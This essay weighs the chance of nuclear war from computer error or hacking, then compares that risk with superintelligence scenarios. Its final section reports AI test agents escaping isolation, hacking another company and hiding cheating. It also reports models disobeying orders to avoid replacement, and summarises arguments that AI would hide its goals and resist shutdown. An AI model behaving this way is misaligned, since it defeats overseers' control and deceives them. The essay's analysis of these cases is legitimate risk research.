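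The NSA helps supply the codes for American nuclear weapons, though there is no public sign that the outage affected that work. The outage still shows that even a leading security agency can disrupt its own systems while trying to protect them. The problem is harder for missile forces because they need so long to test and install each repair. If AI finds hundreds of flaws at once, commanders will have to choose between leaving some open and installing repairs they have not properly tested. An outage during a crisis could also look like the start of an attack.

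The best approach is probably to use AI heavily to search for flaws but install repairs slowly, starting with repairs to flaws that an intruder could reach. A simple launch computer with no outside connections should have few of these.

### Promises of human control

Governments have responded to the prospect of AI in nuclear command mainly by promising that people will stay in charge. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz say that Britain and France have made similar commitments, but do not mention one by Russia, which inherited the Perimeter system from the Soviet Union.

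The UN General Assembly affirmed in December 2024 that international law applies to military uses of AI. In late 2025 it adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, which urged nuclear-armed states to keep these systems under human control. The United States and Russia were among the few countries that voted against it, and such resolutions are not legally binding.

American law has a similar principle. The defence act that Congress passed in December 2024 states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a statement of policy and sets no penalty for violating it. A stronger bill introduced in 2023 would have barred federal spending on any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

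These promises are useful because they rule out a fully automated launch, and governments give up little by making them. But a president could keep all of them and still order an attack because a classifier had mistaken a research rocket for a missile. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy review went further by promising to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as executing it.

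Leaders have relied on computers for warnings since 1960, so AI would not create this dependence. Whether people can check the computer's answer matters more. In 1979 and 1980, officers rejected false warnings of attack within minutes because they could look at data directly from the sensors. If a machine-learning program combined the data and gave officers only a probability of attack, they could not repeat its calculation in the time available and would have little control beyond approving its result.

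Officers would have real control if they kept a separate display of the sensor data, regularly practised working without the AI, and had clear authority to reject its warnings. Rivals could not easily verify these measures, but a country that kept such a display would be better protected against its own mistakes even if its rivals did nothing.

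## How likely nuclear war by computer error or intrusion is

No computer error or intrusion has started a nuclear war, so nobody can estimate the chance by counting past cases, as insurers do for car crashes. Spencer Graves, who has proposed a method based on the time between nuclear incidents, disagrees with people who reject any figure as speculation. He argues that refusing to speculate has the same practical effect as calling the probability negligible, which is also speculation. Governments that keep missiles ready to launch within minutes are acting on some view of the risk, even if they have never put a number on it.

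### What the record alone can show

Computers have been used to warn of missile attacks since about 1960, and in roughly 65 years no country has launched a nuclear weapon because of a false warning. By the 3/t rule for failure-free tests, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the risk is 3/65, or about 4.6 per cent a year, but the record is also compatible with a risk of one in a million a year.

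Small yearly risks add up. If the yearly risk of nuclear war by computer error or intrusion is a constant p, the chance of at least one such war in a century is 1 − (1 − p)^100. That chance is about 9.5 per cent if the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, about 63 per cent if it is 1 per cent, and about 99 per cent if it is 4.6 per cent. The historical record is therefore consistent with nearly every view of how likely such a war is.

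Counting the one nuclear war that has happened doesn't help estimate the chance of another. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, note that one war in 72 years would suggest an annual probability of 1 in 72, but in 1945 only one country had the bomb and it had no retaliation to fear. They add that the risk changes from year to year with relations between the nuclear powers, so even a much longer record would be an uncertain guide to the next decade.

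### Multiplying the steps

Analysts get further by splitting the path to war into steps, some of which have happened often enough to count. For a launch caused by a false warning during a crisis, the yearly risk is

W × C × B × L,

where W is the number of serious false warnings a year, C is the share of them that fall in a crisis, B is the chance that leaders believe such a warning, and L is the chance that they then launch.

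The data used for the model in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) list either zero or two US threat assessment conferences for each year from 1977 to 1983, an average of 0.86 a year. This is probably an undercount, since Odom had already recorded a third conference for 1978 by June. If Russia has about as many, W is roughly 2 for the two countries together.

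For C, suppose that a crisis as grave as the one over Cuba in 1962 happens once in 50 years and lasts three weeks. The two countries then spend 21 days out of 18,250 in such a crisis, about 1 day in 870. B and L have to be guessed, because no leader is known to have believed a false warning of nuclear attack. With B at 10 per cent and L at 50 per cent, the yearly risk is

2 × (1/870) × 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0115 per cent,

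or a little over 1 per cent in a century.

C lowers this number the most, but most of the uncertainty comes from B and L. W might be anywhere from 1 to 4. C could vary about fourteenfold, from one 13-day crisis in a century to three 30-day crises in 50 years. The product of B and L could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 50 per cent, a five-hundredfold range that better data on computer faults would hardly narrow.

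The calculation also leaves out false warnings in calm periods, which outnumber those in crises by about 870 to one. The total risk would double if leaders launched after just one in 17,000 of these calm-period warnings, and past experience cannot rule out a chance that small. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether a leader might ever launch on a warning outside a crisis, although most discussion is about crises.

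### A fuller model

Barrett and colleagues built a more elaborate version for the United States and Russia. They drew a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the combinations of events that could cause it. They multiplied probabilities where several conditions must all hold and added rates where any one of several events is enough. The tree has branches for calm and crisis, and for ordinary false warnings and terrorist nuclear explosions that one country mistakes for an attack by the other. They treated each kind of event as a Poisson process, in which events happen independently at a constant average rate.

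The analysts gave most inputs a range instead of a single value. The yearly chance of a crisis, for example, ran from zero to 6 per cent, with 2 per cent the most likely. A computer then drew a value from each range, calculated the risk and repeated this 10,000 times. The analysts ran the model once assuming that leaders might launch even in calm times, and once assuming that they would launch only in a crisis.

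| Yearly risk of a launch on a false warning | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Range covering 90% of results | 0.02–7% | 0.001–5% |
| Median if one country keeps its missile submarines far from the other's coast | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Median if both do | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Median if one country lowers its alert half the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
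| Median if both do | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Even the crisis-only results are far above the 0.0115 per cent in the simple calculation, partly because the model counts many more warnings as serious once a crisis begins. US officers held between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year over possible threats. In calm times nearly all end at the lowest level, but in a crisis the model counts a possible threat as a serious warning if officers can't resolve it before leaders must decide.

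The modelled risk depends heavily on how long leaders have to decide. If officers take 3.5 minutes on average to resolve an alarm, and the times follow an exponential distribution, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/3.5). Barrett and colleagues list the decision times they use in an *Appendix and Supplement* (2013). For a US president facing intercontinental missiles in a crisis, the most likely value is about 20 minutes, which leaves 0.3 per cent of alarms unresolved. For missiles from a nearby submarine it is 3.25 minutes, which leaves 40 per cent. For a Russian leader facing submarine missiles it is practically zero, which leaves nearly all of them unresolved. Moving submarines away from the other side's coast therefore greatly lowers the modelled risk, even with no improvement in sensor accuracy.

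The weakest inputs are the chances that a leader would launch. Before counting any cases, Barrett and colleagues treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n opportunities and no launch, the average estimate is 1/(n + 2). They found no comparable case during a crisis, so the average for a crisis is one half. They counted one case in calm times, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, which gives an average of one third.

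A one-in-three chance that a leader would start a nuclear war in peacetime because of a false warning is very hard to believe. Yeltsin had satellites that showed no attack from the American missile fields, and Podvig doubts that Soviet doctrine allowed a launch before the first explosion. The assumption has a large effect on the result, as a rough calculation with averages shows. At 1.7 a year, the two countries would have had some 63 serious false warnings between 1975 and 2012. If none of these led to a missile attack conference, the formula gives a 1/65 chance that the next one will. Multiplying 1.7 by 1/65 and by 1/3 gives 0.9 per cent a year, nearly the whole difference between the two means in the table. If the chance of launch were one in thirty, this part of the risk would fall to 0.09 per cent.

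The same formula, applied only to 37 years without a war, gives 1/39, or 2.6 per cent a year. The model's mean of 2 per cent is close to that, which suggests that it depends more on how the analysts handled ignorance than on what they knew about warning systems. They expect that they overestimated some inputs, but also that the model misses ways for things to go wrong, and they advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values. Comparing rows of the table is more useful than relying on any single figure in it.

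Five years later, two of the three took a more cautious line. Baum and colleagues extended the fault tree to 14 routes to nuclear war, involving any countries, and collected 60 historical incidents to go with it, but declined to calculate a probability because it would have required "considerable guesswork". At the top of their tree is the equation

λ = (λ_T × P_T) + (λ_F × P_F).

The first term gives the rate of deliberate first strikes, which is the rate of threats that might provoke one multiplied by the chance that a threat does. The second gives the rate of launches by a country that wrongly believes it is already under nuclear attack, which is the rate of such beliefs multiplied by the chance that one leads to a launch. Computer errors and forged warnings mostly belong in the second term, but intrusions that frighten a rival into striking first belong in the first term. A model that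 includes only false warnings therefore underestimates the danger from hacking.

Baum and colleagues also describe a model that the cryptographer Martin Hellman published in 2008. Hellman estimated that 0.06 events a year could start a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, each with a one-third chance of doing so. He put the chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50 per cent, and used the same range for the chance that this use leads to full-scale war. Multiplying these figures gives a 0.02 to 0.5 per cent chance of full-scale war each year. The 25-fold spread comes entirely from the last two steps, since Hellman used single values for the others.

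### What forecasters think

Another approach is to ask people for their overall judgement. The largest survey of this kind, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), questioned 110 nuclear specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The median specialist gave a 5 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent. These figures cover every cause, including deliberate war.

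One question was about inadvertent attacks, in which a country wrongly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. The survey used the same definition as Barrett and colleagues. The median specialist gave such an attack a 1.3 per cent chance by 2030, and the median superforecaster 0.1 per cent, or roughly 0.2 and 0.02 per cent a year over about six years. The two groups were much closer on a deliberate attack, with medians of 1 and 0.5 per cent, than on an inadvertent one, the kind that a computer error might cause.

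The superforecasters' records are a reason to lean towards their lower figure, but they earned those records on questions that were settled reasonably soon and came up often enough to learn from. Nobody has a record of forecasting nuclear wars. In 2005 a survey of specialists for Senator Richard Lugar found a median forecast of 20 per cent for a nuclear attack somewhere within ten years. No attack happened, but the forecast implied an 80 per cent chance of that, so the absence of an attack is only weak evidence that specialists are too pessimistic.

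Individual estimates also vary far more than the medians show. Only half of the specialists put the chance of an inadvertent attack between 0.1 and 10 per cent. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), 36 experts and forecasters estimated how imaginary crises might escalate. Their estimates of the chance of all-out nuclear war in one scenario involving China differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis were replayed every second, one participant's estimate would imply an eleven-second wait for the first all-out war, and another's would imply a wait far longer than the age of the universe.

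The estimates below are not strictly comparable, because they cover different countries and events. The last column assumes that the yearly risk stays constant.

| Estimate | What it covers | Per year | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record since 1960, upper bound | Launch on a false warning | 4.6% | 99% |
| Barrett and colleagues, median | The same, by the US or Russia | 0.9% | 60% |
| Barrett and colleagues, median, crisis only | The same, by the US or Russia | 0.3% | 26% |
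| Hellman | Full-scale US-Russian war growing out of a crisis | 0.02–0.5% | 2–39% |
| Williams and colleagues, specialists | Inadvertent attack by any country | 0.2% | 20% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | Inadvertent attack by any country | 0.02% | 2% |
| Simple product with guessed inputs | Launch on a false warning in a crisis | 0.01% | 1% |

The most defensible estimate of the risk of nuclear war by computer error or intrusion seems to be between 0.01 and 0.3 per cent a year. To argue for a higher figure, one would have to assume that leaders are surprisingly willing to launch in peacetime, and to argue for a lower one, one would have to be confident about how they would behave in a crisis that nobody has observed. Because such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people, even a yearly risk of 0.01 per cent is serious.

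### What near misses are evidence of

People who study past incidents disagree about how close those incidents came to nuclear war. Baum and colleagues contrast Patricia Lewis and her co-authors, who argued in 2014 that many came quite close, with Bruno Tertrais, who argued in 2017 that none since 1945 did.

The number of near misses can't settle how likely such a war is. Suppose there were n serious false warnings in 65 years and none led to a launch. The upper bound on the chance that a warning leads to a launch is then about 3/n, and warnings occur at a rate of n/65 a year. Their product is 3/65 a year, whatever n is. A newly declassified false warning raises the estimated rate of warnings but lowers the bound on the chance of a launch per warning by the same factor.

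How far each incident got is more informative. In June 1980 officers had several independent reasons to distrust their screens, which supports Hart and Goldwater's view that the system as a whole worked. An incident in which all but one of the safeguards failed is evidence of danger, even if it ended harmlessly. In November 1961, Strategic Air Command lost contact with the warning radar in Greenland and with NORAD at the same moment, and ordered its bomber crews to prepare for take-off. The two lines were supposed to be separate, but both ran through a single telephone switch in Colorado, which had failed. The crew of a bomber near Greenland contacted the radar station and found that nothing was wrong. Planners had been counting on the backup that failed, so the right response was to trust similar backups less.

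An incident is also weaker evidence of today's risk if it led to a repair, such as a new message format or a separate test centre, than if nobody found its cause. Baum and colleagues also include incidents that historians dispute, such as a mistaken order to launch 32 missiles that crews on Okinawa reportedly received in October 1962. Counting all the disputed incidents fully would exaggerate the danger, but leaving them all out would probably understate it.

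### Whether the steps are independent

Multiplying W by C assumes that false warnings are no more common in a crisis than at other times. This is doubtful, because the Cuban crisis itself helped to cause a false warning. On 28 October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile was about to hit Florida. They had detected a satellite while a test tape of a simulated attack was running. Another facility should have told them that the satellite was coming, but it was doing other work because of the crisis, and the radars that might have corrected the mistake were not operating.

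Procedures change in a crisis too. Barrett and colleagues' appendix cites Blair's account of how NORAD judged warnings in the Cold War. NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence. In a severe crisis, intelligence would already point to war, so a false reading from one sensor could supply the second sign. NORAD was also prepared to count the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack. If these practices survive, the two-source rule gives the least protection in a severe crisis, when a false warning is most dangerous.

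If serious false warnings became ten times as frequent in a crisis, and leaders believed half of them instead of a tenth, the simple product would rise fiftyfold, from 0.0115 per cent to nearly 0.6 per cent a year, or about 44 per cent in a century. More than a quarter of such crises would then end in a mistaken launch. That seems too pessimistic, but one peaceful outcome in 1962 is hardly enough to rule it out. Leaders might also become more careful in a crisis because they know what is at stake, which would lower the estimate.

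A model can fail in ways its builders never considered. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) illustrates this with the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The bomb's designers understood the physics, but they left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that turned out to matter enormously, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Some allowance for such mistakes belongs in any low estimate. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the simple product has missed something important, and the true risk in that case is 1 per cent a year, the overall risk is

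(0.9 × 0.0115%) + (0.1 × 1%) ≈ 0.11 per cent,

about ten times the original figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

### Whether intrusion has a rate

An intruder, unlike a faulty chip, can choose when to strike. Barrett and colleagues assumed that terrorists would not time a nuclear attack to coincide with a crisis, but acknowledged that this might be false. The problem is worse for hacking. If an intruder waits for a crisis before forging a warning, C could be close to 1 rather than 1 in 870.

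Suppose that someone forges a warning in 1 per cent of grave crises, that leaders believe a well-made forgery half the time, and that they launch in half of those cases. With one grave crisis every 50 years, the yearly risk is 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.005 per cent. Forged warnings would be less than a tenth as common in a crisis as accidental ones, but would add nearly half as much risk as the simple product gives for accidents. An intruder might not need to forge anything if officers treat the loss of a sensor as a sign of attack.

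The 1 per cent in this calculation is a judgement about people, and the record of hardware failures can't inform it. It could change overnight if a government acquired a new method or motive, or fall to zero if engineers fixed the one weakness that intruders were relying on. A long quiet period is also weaker evidence of safety from intrusion than from accidents, because an intruder with a working method has good reason to save it until it is needed. It makes more sense to estimate intrusion separately from the random rates, starting with who has the means and the motive. Red teams can then measure how often a forged warning gets past trained officers in an exercise, but no test can measure how likely somebody is to attempt an intrusion.

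### Taking missiles off high alert

Missiles on high alert can be launched within minutes of an order, which makes launch on warning possible. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2016) argues that this option greatly increases the risk of a mistaken launch without appreciably improving security. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has also called for taking American and Russian weapons off prompt launch and for better protecting warning systems against hackers.

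In the model, the proposal reduces L. A leader who can't launch for several hours will learn that a warning was false before being able to act on it, whether it was caused by a faulty chip, the Moon or a hacker. This is a considerable advantage because L is one of the least understood factors, and the proposal works whatever the value of L is.

Barrett and colleagues tested a milder version that Podvig had suggested, in which each country secretly takes its forces off alert for part of the time. If both did so half the time, the median risk would fall by about half. This follows directly from the assumption that no false warning could lead to a launch while forces were off alert. If both countries stayed off alert in calm times and went back on alert in every crisis, the mean risk would fall from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, the figure in their table for crises alone.

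Critics of taking missiles off alert worry mainly about what would happen in a crisis. If relations collapsed after two countries had both taken this step, whichever restored its alert sooner could, for a time, destroy missiles that the other could not yet launch. Each would therefore have a reason to hurry, and each might read the other's hurry as preparation for an attack. Technicians returning to the silos would be visible in satellite images. Restoring the alert, which neither country has to do today, would become an early step in every serious confrontation.

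The Carnegie Endowment workshops give this objection some support. Participants' estimates implied that if an adversary of the United States alerts its nuclear forces in a crisis, there is a 40 to 45 per cent chance that it does so before 100 people have died, not counting those killed at the outset. The study singled out preventing such early alerts as a promising way to reduce risk, but taking missiles off alert in peacetime could make them more common.

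Suppose that lower alert cuts the risk of war by 1 percentage point a year in calm times, the difference between the two means in Barrett and colleagues' table, and that a grave crisis comes once in 50 years. The race to restore alert would have to raise the chance of war in each crisis by 50 percentage points to cancel the benefit, which is hardly credible. But if the calm-time risk is only 0.01 per cent a year, an increase of half a percentage point per crisis would be enough. The critics' objection is therefore serious for anyone who thinks leaders would never launch outside a crisis, but weak for anyone who finds Barrett and colleagues' figures plausible.

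Podvig's solution to the race is to keep alert levels secret. If neither country can tell when the other's forces are off alert, neither can pick a moment to attack. But neither can verify that the other has taken its forces off alert at all, and if one country learned to detect the other's alert level first, it would gain the advantage that secrecy was meant to deny. In a 2020 summary of the research, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where Barrett and Baum worked, said that analysts should assess the effect on intentional war before anyone recommends either lowering alert levels or moving submarines. The submarine proposal has a similar weakness, since a country could exploit the other's trust by sending its submarines back for a surprise attack.

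Submarines also make the race less urgent, because a country that can retaliate from the sea gains little by rushing to restore its land-based missiles. This applies better to the United States than to any country that keeps most of its submarines in port.

The United States could avoid most of the problem by changing its launch plans while keeping its missiles ready. A president could rule out launching on sensor reports alone and remove that option from the prepared plans. The missiles would not need to be made ready again in a crisis, so there would be no race to do so. Russia could not verify the change, and a later president could quickly reverse it. Deterrence might weaken somewhat if an enemy came to believe it could destroy the missiles in their silos before they were launched. But the change would make a mistaken American launch much less likely, even if Russia did nothing in return.

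## How the risk compares with superintelligence scenarios

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger" (quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). Taken literally, this means that building superhuman AI is more dangerous than keeping nuclear weapons. The two dangers are hard to compare because nuclear weapons and the computers that control them already exist, while superintelligence does not.

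### The superintelligence argument

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the core of the superintelligence argument in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design still better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

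In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to keep itself running and acquire resources. He also argued that it might hide its intentions until nobody could stop it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares applied this argument to current AI methods in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and nobody fully understands what the numbers do. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers can make such a system competent but can't choose its goals, which are "vanishingly unlikely" to match human values.

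The argument has four premises:

1. People will build machines that exceed them in nearly every field, including AI research.
2. Some of these machines will be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their makers did not intend.
3. Those goals will bring the machines into conflict with people, over resources or over being switched off.
4. The machines will win, and people will die out or permanently lose control of their future.

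The first premise is much easier to believe than it was in 2014, because a single model can now write software, prove theorems and break into simulated company networks.

Some evidence for the second comes from an accident. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment found unexpected ways to communicate with each other, reached the internet and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Some agents had cheated on tasks they could not complete honestly and tried to hide it. OpenAI worked out what had happened only afterwards. The agents did things OpenAI had not intended, but cheating on a flawed test is very different from wanting to get rid of humanity.

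The computer scientist Yann LeCun disputes the third premise, arguing that a machine will not want to preserve itself unless somebody programs it to. His argument now looks weaker. In tests that Anthropic published in June 2025, to avoid being replaced, models sometimes disobeyed direct orders even when people in the scenario would die as a result, and nobody had programmed them to do so. The scenarios were artificial, though.

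Yudkowsky and Soares support the fourth premise with an analogy to chess. A person can be sure of losing to the best chess program without being able to predict its moves, which is a good reason not to demand a detailed account of how a superintelligence would win. But both chess players start with the same pieces, whereas a new machine would start with no army, factories or power stations unless people handed them over.

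The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put numbers on a similar chain of premises in 2021. Rose Hadshar lists them in a summary of AI forecasts. Carlsmith gave a 65 per cent chance that people could build sufficiently capable systems by 2070, 80 per cent that they would have strong incentives to, 40 per cent that safe versions would be much harder to build than superficially attractive unsafe ones, and 65 per cent that some of the unsafe ones would do enormous damage by seeking power. Each number assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the chance of all four is

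0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 ≈ 14 per cent.

His estimate of a permanent catastrophe fell to 5 per cent when he allowed for the chance that people would regain control. He later raised it to more than 10 per cent. Yudkowsky objects that people who split a claim into steps rarely give any step a probability close to 1, so the product is low however strong the case is. The objection is reasonable, but being nearly certain of doom would still require being nearly certain of every premise, and the evidence for the third and fourth is far from strong enough for that.

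### Machines too dumb for the trust people place in them

In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017), the Edinburgh computer scientist Alan Bundy argues that the danger comes from machines that are "too dumb". People watch a program do one difficult thing well, assume it has general good sense, and rely on it for things it can't do. A medical program, for example, might recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it was never built to recognise. Bundy thinks such mistakes threaten individuals, and would threaten humanity only if people were "stupid enough" to let a dumb machine unleash weapons of mass destruction on its own. He thinks people came close to doing so with the Strategic Defense Initiative.

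One of his two main reasons for dismissing superintelligence is that intelligence has many dimensions, so machines can't simply move up a single scale and pass humans. He is probably right about intelligence, but a machine could be worse than people at many things and still be extremely dangerous if it were much better at hacking, persuasion and engineering.

Bundy's other reason is that AI systems stay narrow. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could not pick up a chess piece, and AlphaGo could only play Go. That was a fair description of the leading systems when he wrote, but general-purpose models have since made it outdated. Bundy had lived through several cycles of excitement about AI and did not expect a machine with general abilities soon. His prediction that the gaps in machines' abilities would shrink but not disappear has held up better. Models can still behave very differently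 when a task changes slightly, as GPT-5.2 did in Payne's war games once it faced a deadline.

Bundy's point about misplaced trust applies to general-purpose models as well as narrow systems, and general-purpose models may have made the problem worse. Nobody would have asked a chess computer whether a missile warning was real. People are much more likely to ask a model that answers most questions well, and they have less reason to suspect that its answer is wrong.

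His exception for weapons of mass destruction is also too narrow. Bundy is reassured that a human could prevent retaliation during past false warnings, so he worries mainly about machines that could launch weapons on their own. But a machine with no power over the weapons could still cause a war by giving a president false information.

He suggests that AI systems should contain a model of their own limits and warn users when a case falls outside them. This would improve missile warning. A classifier that flagged the Norwegian rocket of 1995 as unlike anything in its training data would have been more useful than one that could only answer "missile" or "harmless". Engineers would still struggle to test such a feature, because the tests would need to include cases they had not anticipated.

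Bundy was building on *Rise of Concerns about AI* (2015), in which Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz played down fears of superintelligence but listed several nearer dangers, including programming errors, cyberattacks, confusion when people and machines share control, and systems that carry out an instruction literally instead of doing what the user meant. Bundy attributes all of these to machines being too dumb. That explanation fits most of the list, but not the systems that take instructions literally, because a system that pursues the wrong goal becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. This is the second premise of the superintelligence argument on a smaller scale. The dangers of dumb machines also aren't evidence that smarter ones would be safe.

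*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), by Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas, offers a more useful way to relate the two risks. They argue that researchers who study human extinction focus too much on hazards, the dramatic events that might strike, and too little on vulnerabilities, the weaknesses that let an event do great harm. A society with enough weaknesses could succumb to an ordinary event. The false warnings of June 1980 illustrate this. The 46-cent chip behind them was a trivial hazard, but it mattered because it fed false reports to forces that could launch within minutes.

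Concentrating on vulnerabilities works very well against accidents, because a chip fault does not adapt to engineers' fixes. It works less well against a superintelligence, which could search for any weakness that remained.

### How many people would die

Researchers have used climate and crop models to estimate the effects of a war in which 4,400 warheads hit cities and industrial areas in the United States, Russia, China and several allied countries. The explosions alone would kill 360 million people. The burning cities would send about 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, blocking sunlight for years. Calories from the main crops would fall by about 90 per cent, and more than 5 billion people would have no food by the end of the second year. Even a war between India and Pakistan with 100 much smaller weapons would kill about 27 million people directly and leave 255 million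 without food.

These famine figures assume that countries stop trading food. The largest war between India and Pakistan that the modellers considered would produce 47 million tonnes of soot. Even then, there would be enough food for everyone if the survivors shared it equally across the world, wasted none and ate all the grain now fed to animals. Nobody can count on that much cooperation after a nuclear war, but the size of the famine depends on political decisions as well as on the amount of soot.

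A committee of American scientists reviewed this research for the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), but did no modelling of its own and did not consider radioactive fallout. Its largest scenario used 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as the model above. The committee thought a country would more plausibly fire about half its arsenal than all of it. It also warned that every step adds uncertainty, from the choice of targets to the behaviour of food markets.

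The most important disagreement is over how much soot would rise above the rain and stay up for years. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, an article for the Arms Control Association, reports that scientists mostly agree that severe cooling would follow if a large amount rose that high. University researchers generally think a large amount would, while scientists at the American nuclear weapons laboratories are more doubtful. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interests influence their findings. Some forecasters instead suspect bias among the researchers who predict a nuclear winter, because many of them have also campaigned for arms control, but possible bias on either side doesn't settle how high the soot would rise. A United Nations panel is expected to publish a study in 2027.

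Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, led a 2025 study of whether an AI that wanted to exterminate humanity could do it with nuclear weapons, diseases or climate change. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he explains that nuclear war would not kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads at the places with the most to burn, the attack would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and could not contaminate all the world's farmland.

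If a hostile AI that controlled every warhead would probably fail to kill everyone, a war started by a faulty computer would probably not kill everyone either, because the two sides would fire fewer warheads and aim them at each other. Vermeer's team thought it possible for an AI to cause extinction by other means, such as combining several engineered diseases or secretly arranging the manufacture of a few hundred million tonnes of very powerful greenhouse gases. Diseases alone would have to kill more than 99.99 per cent of people, since even that rate would leave more than 800,000 alive.

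Nuclear war also leaves a better chance of recovery. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, and a nuclear war would probably leave hundreds of millions, many of them in places such as Australia and New Zealand. Trade would be ruined and the climate damaged, but no enemy would be trying to stop the survivors from rebuilding. A superintelligence that had taken over could prevent people from ever regaining control, even if it let them live.

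### Evidence, human error and remedies

Much of the evidence about nuclear computers comes from false warnings and equipment failures that have actually happened. It is weakest on the last step, a leader's decision to launch. For superintelligence, nearly every step after the first rests on argument, supported by laboratory tests and a few incidents. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios cites, concluded that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. But evidence about AI can go out of date within months, so this finding is less reassuring than a similar one about a missile silo would be.

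People can stop the two disasters at different points. Duty officers, their commanders and a president each have a chance to doubt a false warning before it leads to a launch. With a superintelligence, people would make the decisive mistakes earlier, when they built it and gave it access to the world, and they might get no chance to correct them.

Vermeer emphasises that the machine would also need to have extinction as an objective, control the physical systems that could cause it, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep going after human society had collapsed. Nuclear war clearly could happen by accident, but he says that none of his team's scenarios could. He concedes that somebody might unintentionally create a machine with all four abilities, so the danger could still begin with an accident. An AI could also take permanent control without exterminating anyone, which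 his study did not consider.

The remedies for nuclear risk are more familiar than those for superintelligence, and mostly easier. A country can keep a separate display of its sensor data, repair its warning computers or rule out launching on sensor reports alone, whatever its rivals do. For superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares want every country to halt the development of powerful general AI, with a possible exception for narrow systems. The plan could fail if one large country refused. The alternative is to learn how to give machines the right goals. Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that his company did not yet have a way to do this for superintelligence and was not close to finding one.

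Trying to reduce the risk from superintelligence could increase the risk of nuclear war. In a 2023 article for *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large AI training runs. His position follows from his premises, because some people would survive a nuclear war and he thinks nobody would survive a superintelligence. Someone who puts the risk from superintelligence at 1 per cent is likely to find his position reckless.

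### Comparing the probabilities

The philosopher Toby Ord made the best-known comparison in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10 from misaligned AI. He defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, including by extinction or a permanent loss of control.

The Forecasting Research Institute gathered a wider range of opinion in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and published the results in 2023. The 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest specialists, made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so the institute rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. The table shows the median forecasts for 2100, with Ord's estimates for comparison. A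 catastrophe here means that more than 10 per cent of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| Estimate | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 4% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, specialists in each risk | 8% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.074% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, specialists in each risk | 0.55% | 3% |
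| Existential catastrophe by 2120, Ord | 0.1% | 10% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction. Dividing their median forecast for extinction by their median for catastrophe suggests that about 1 in 54 nuclear catastrophes would kill nearly everyone, compared with about 1 in 6 AI catastrophes. The calculation is rough because the medians for different questions may come from different people, but the result is consistent with Vermeer's view that nuclear weapons are a poor way to exterminate humanity.

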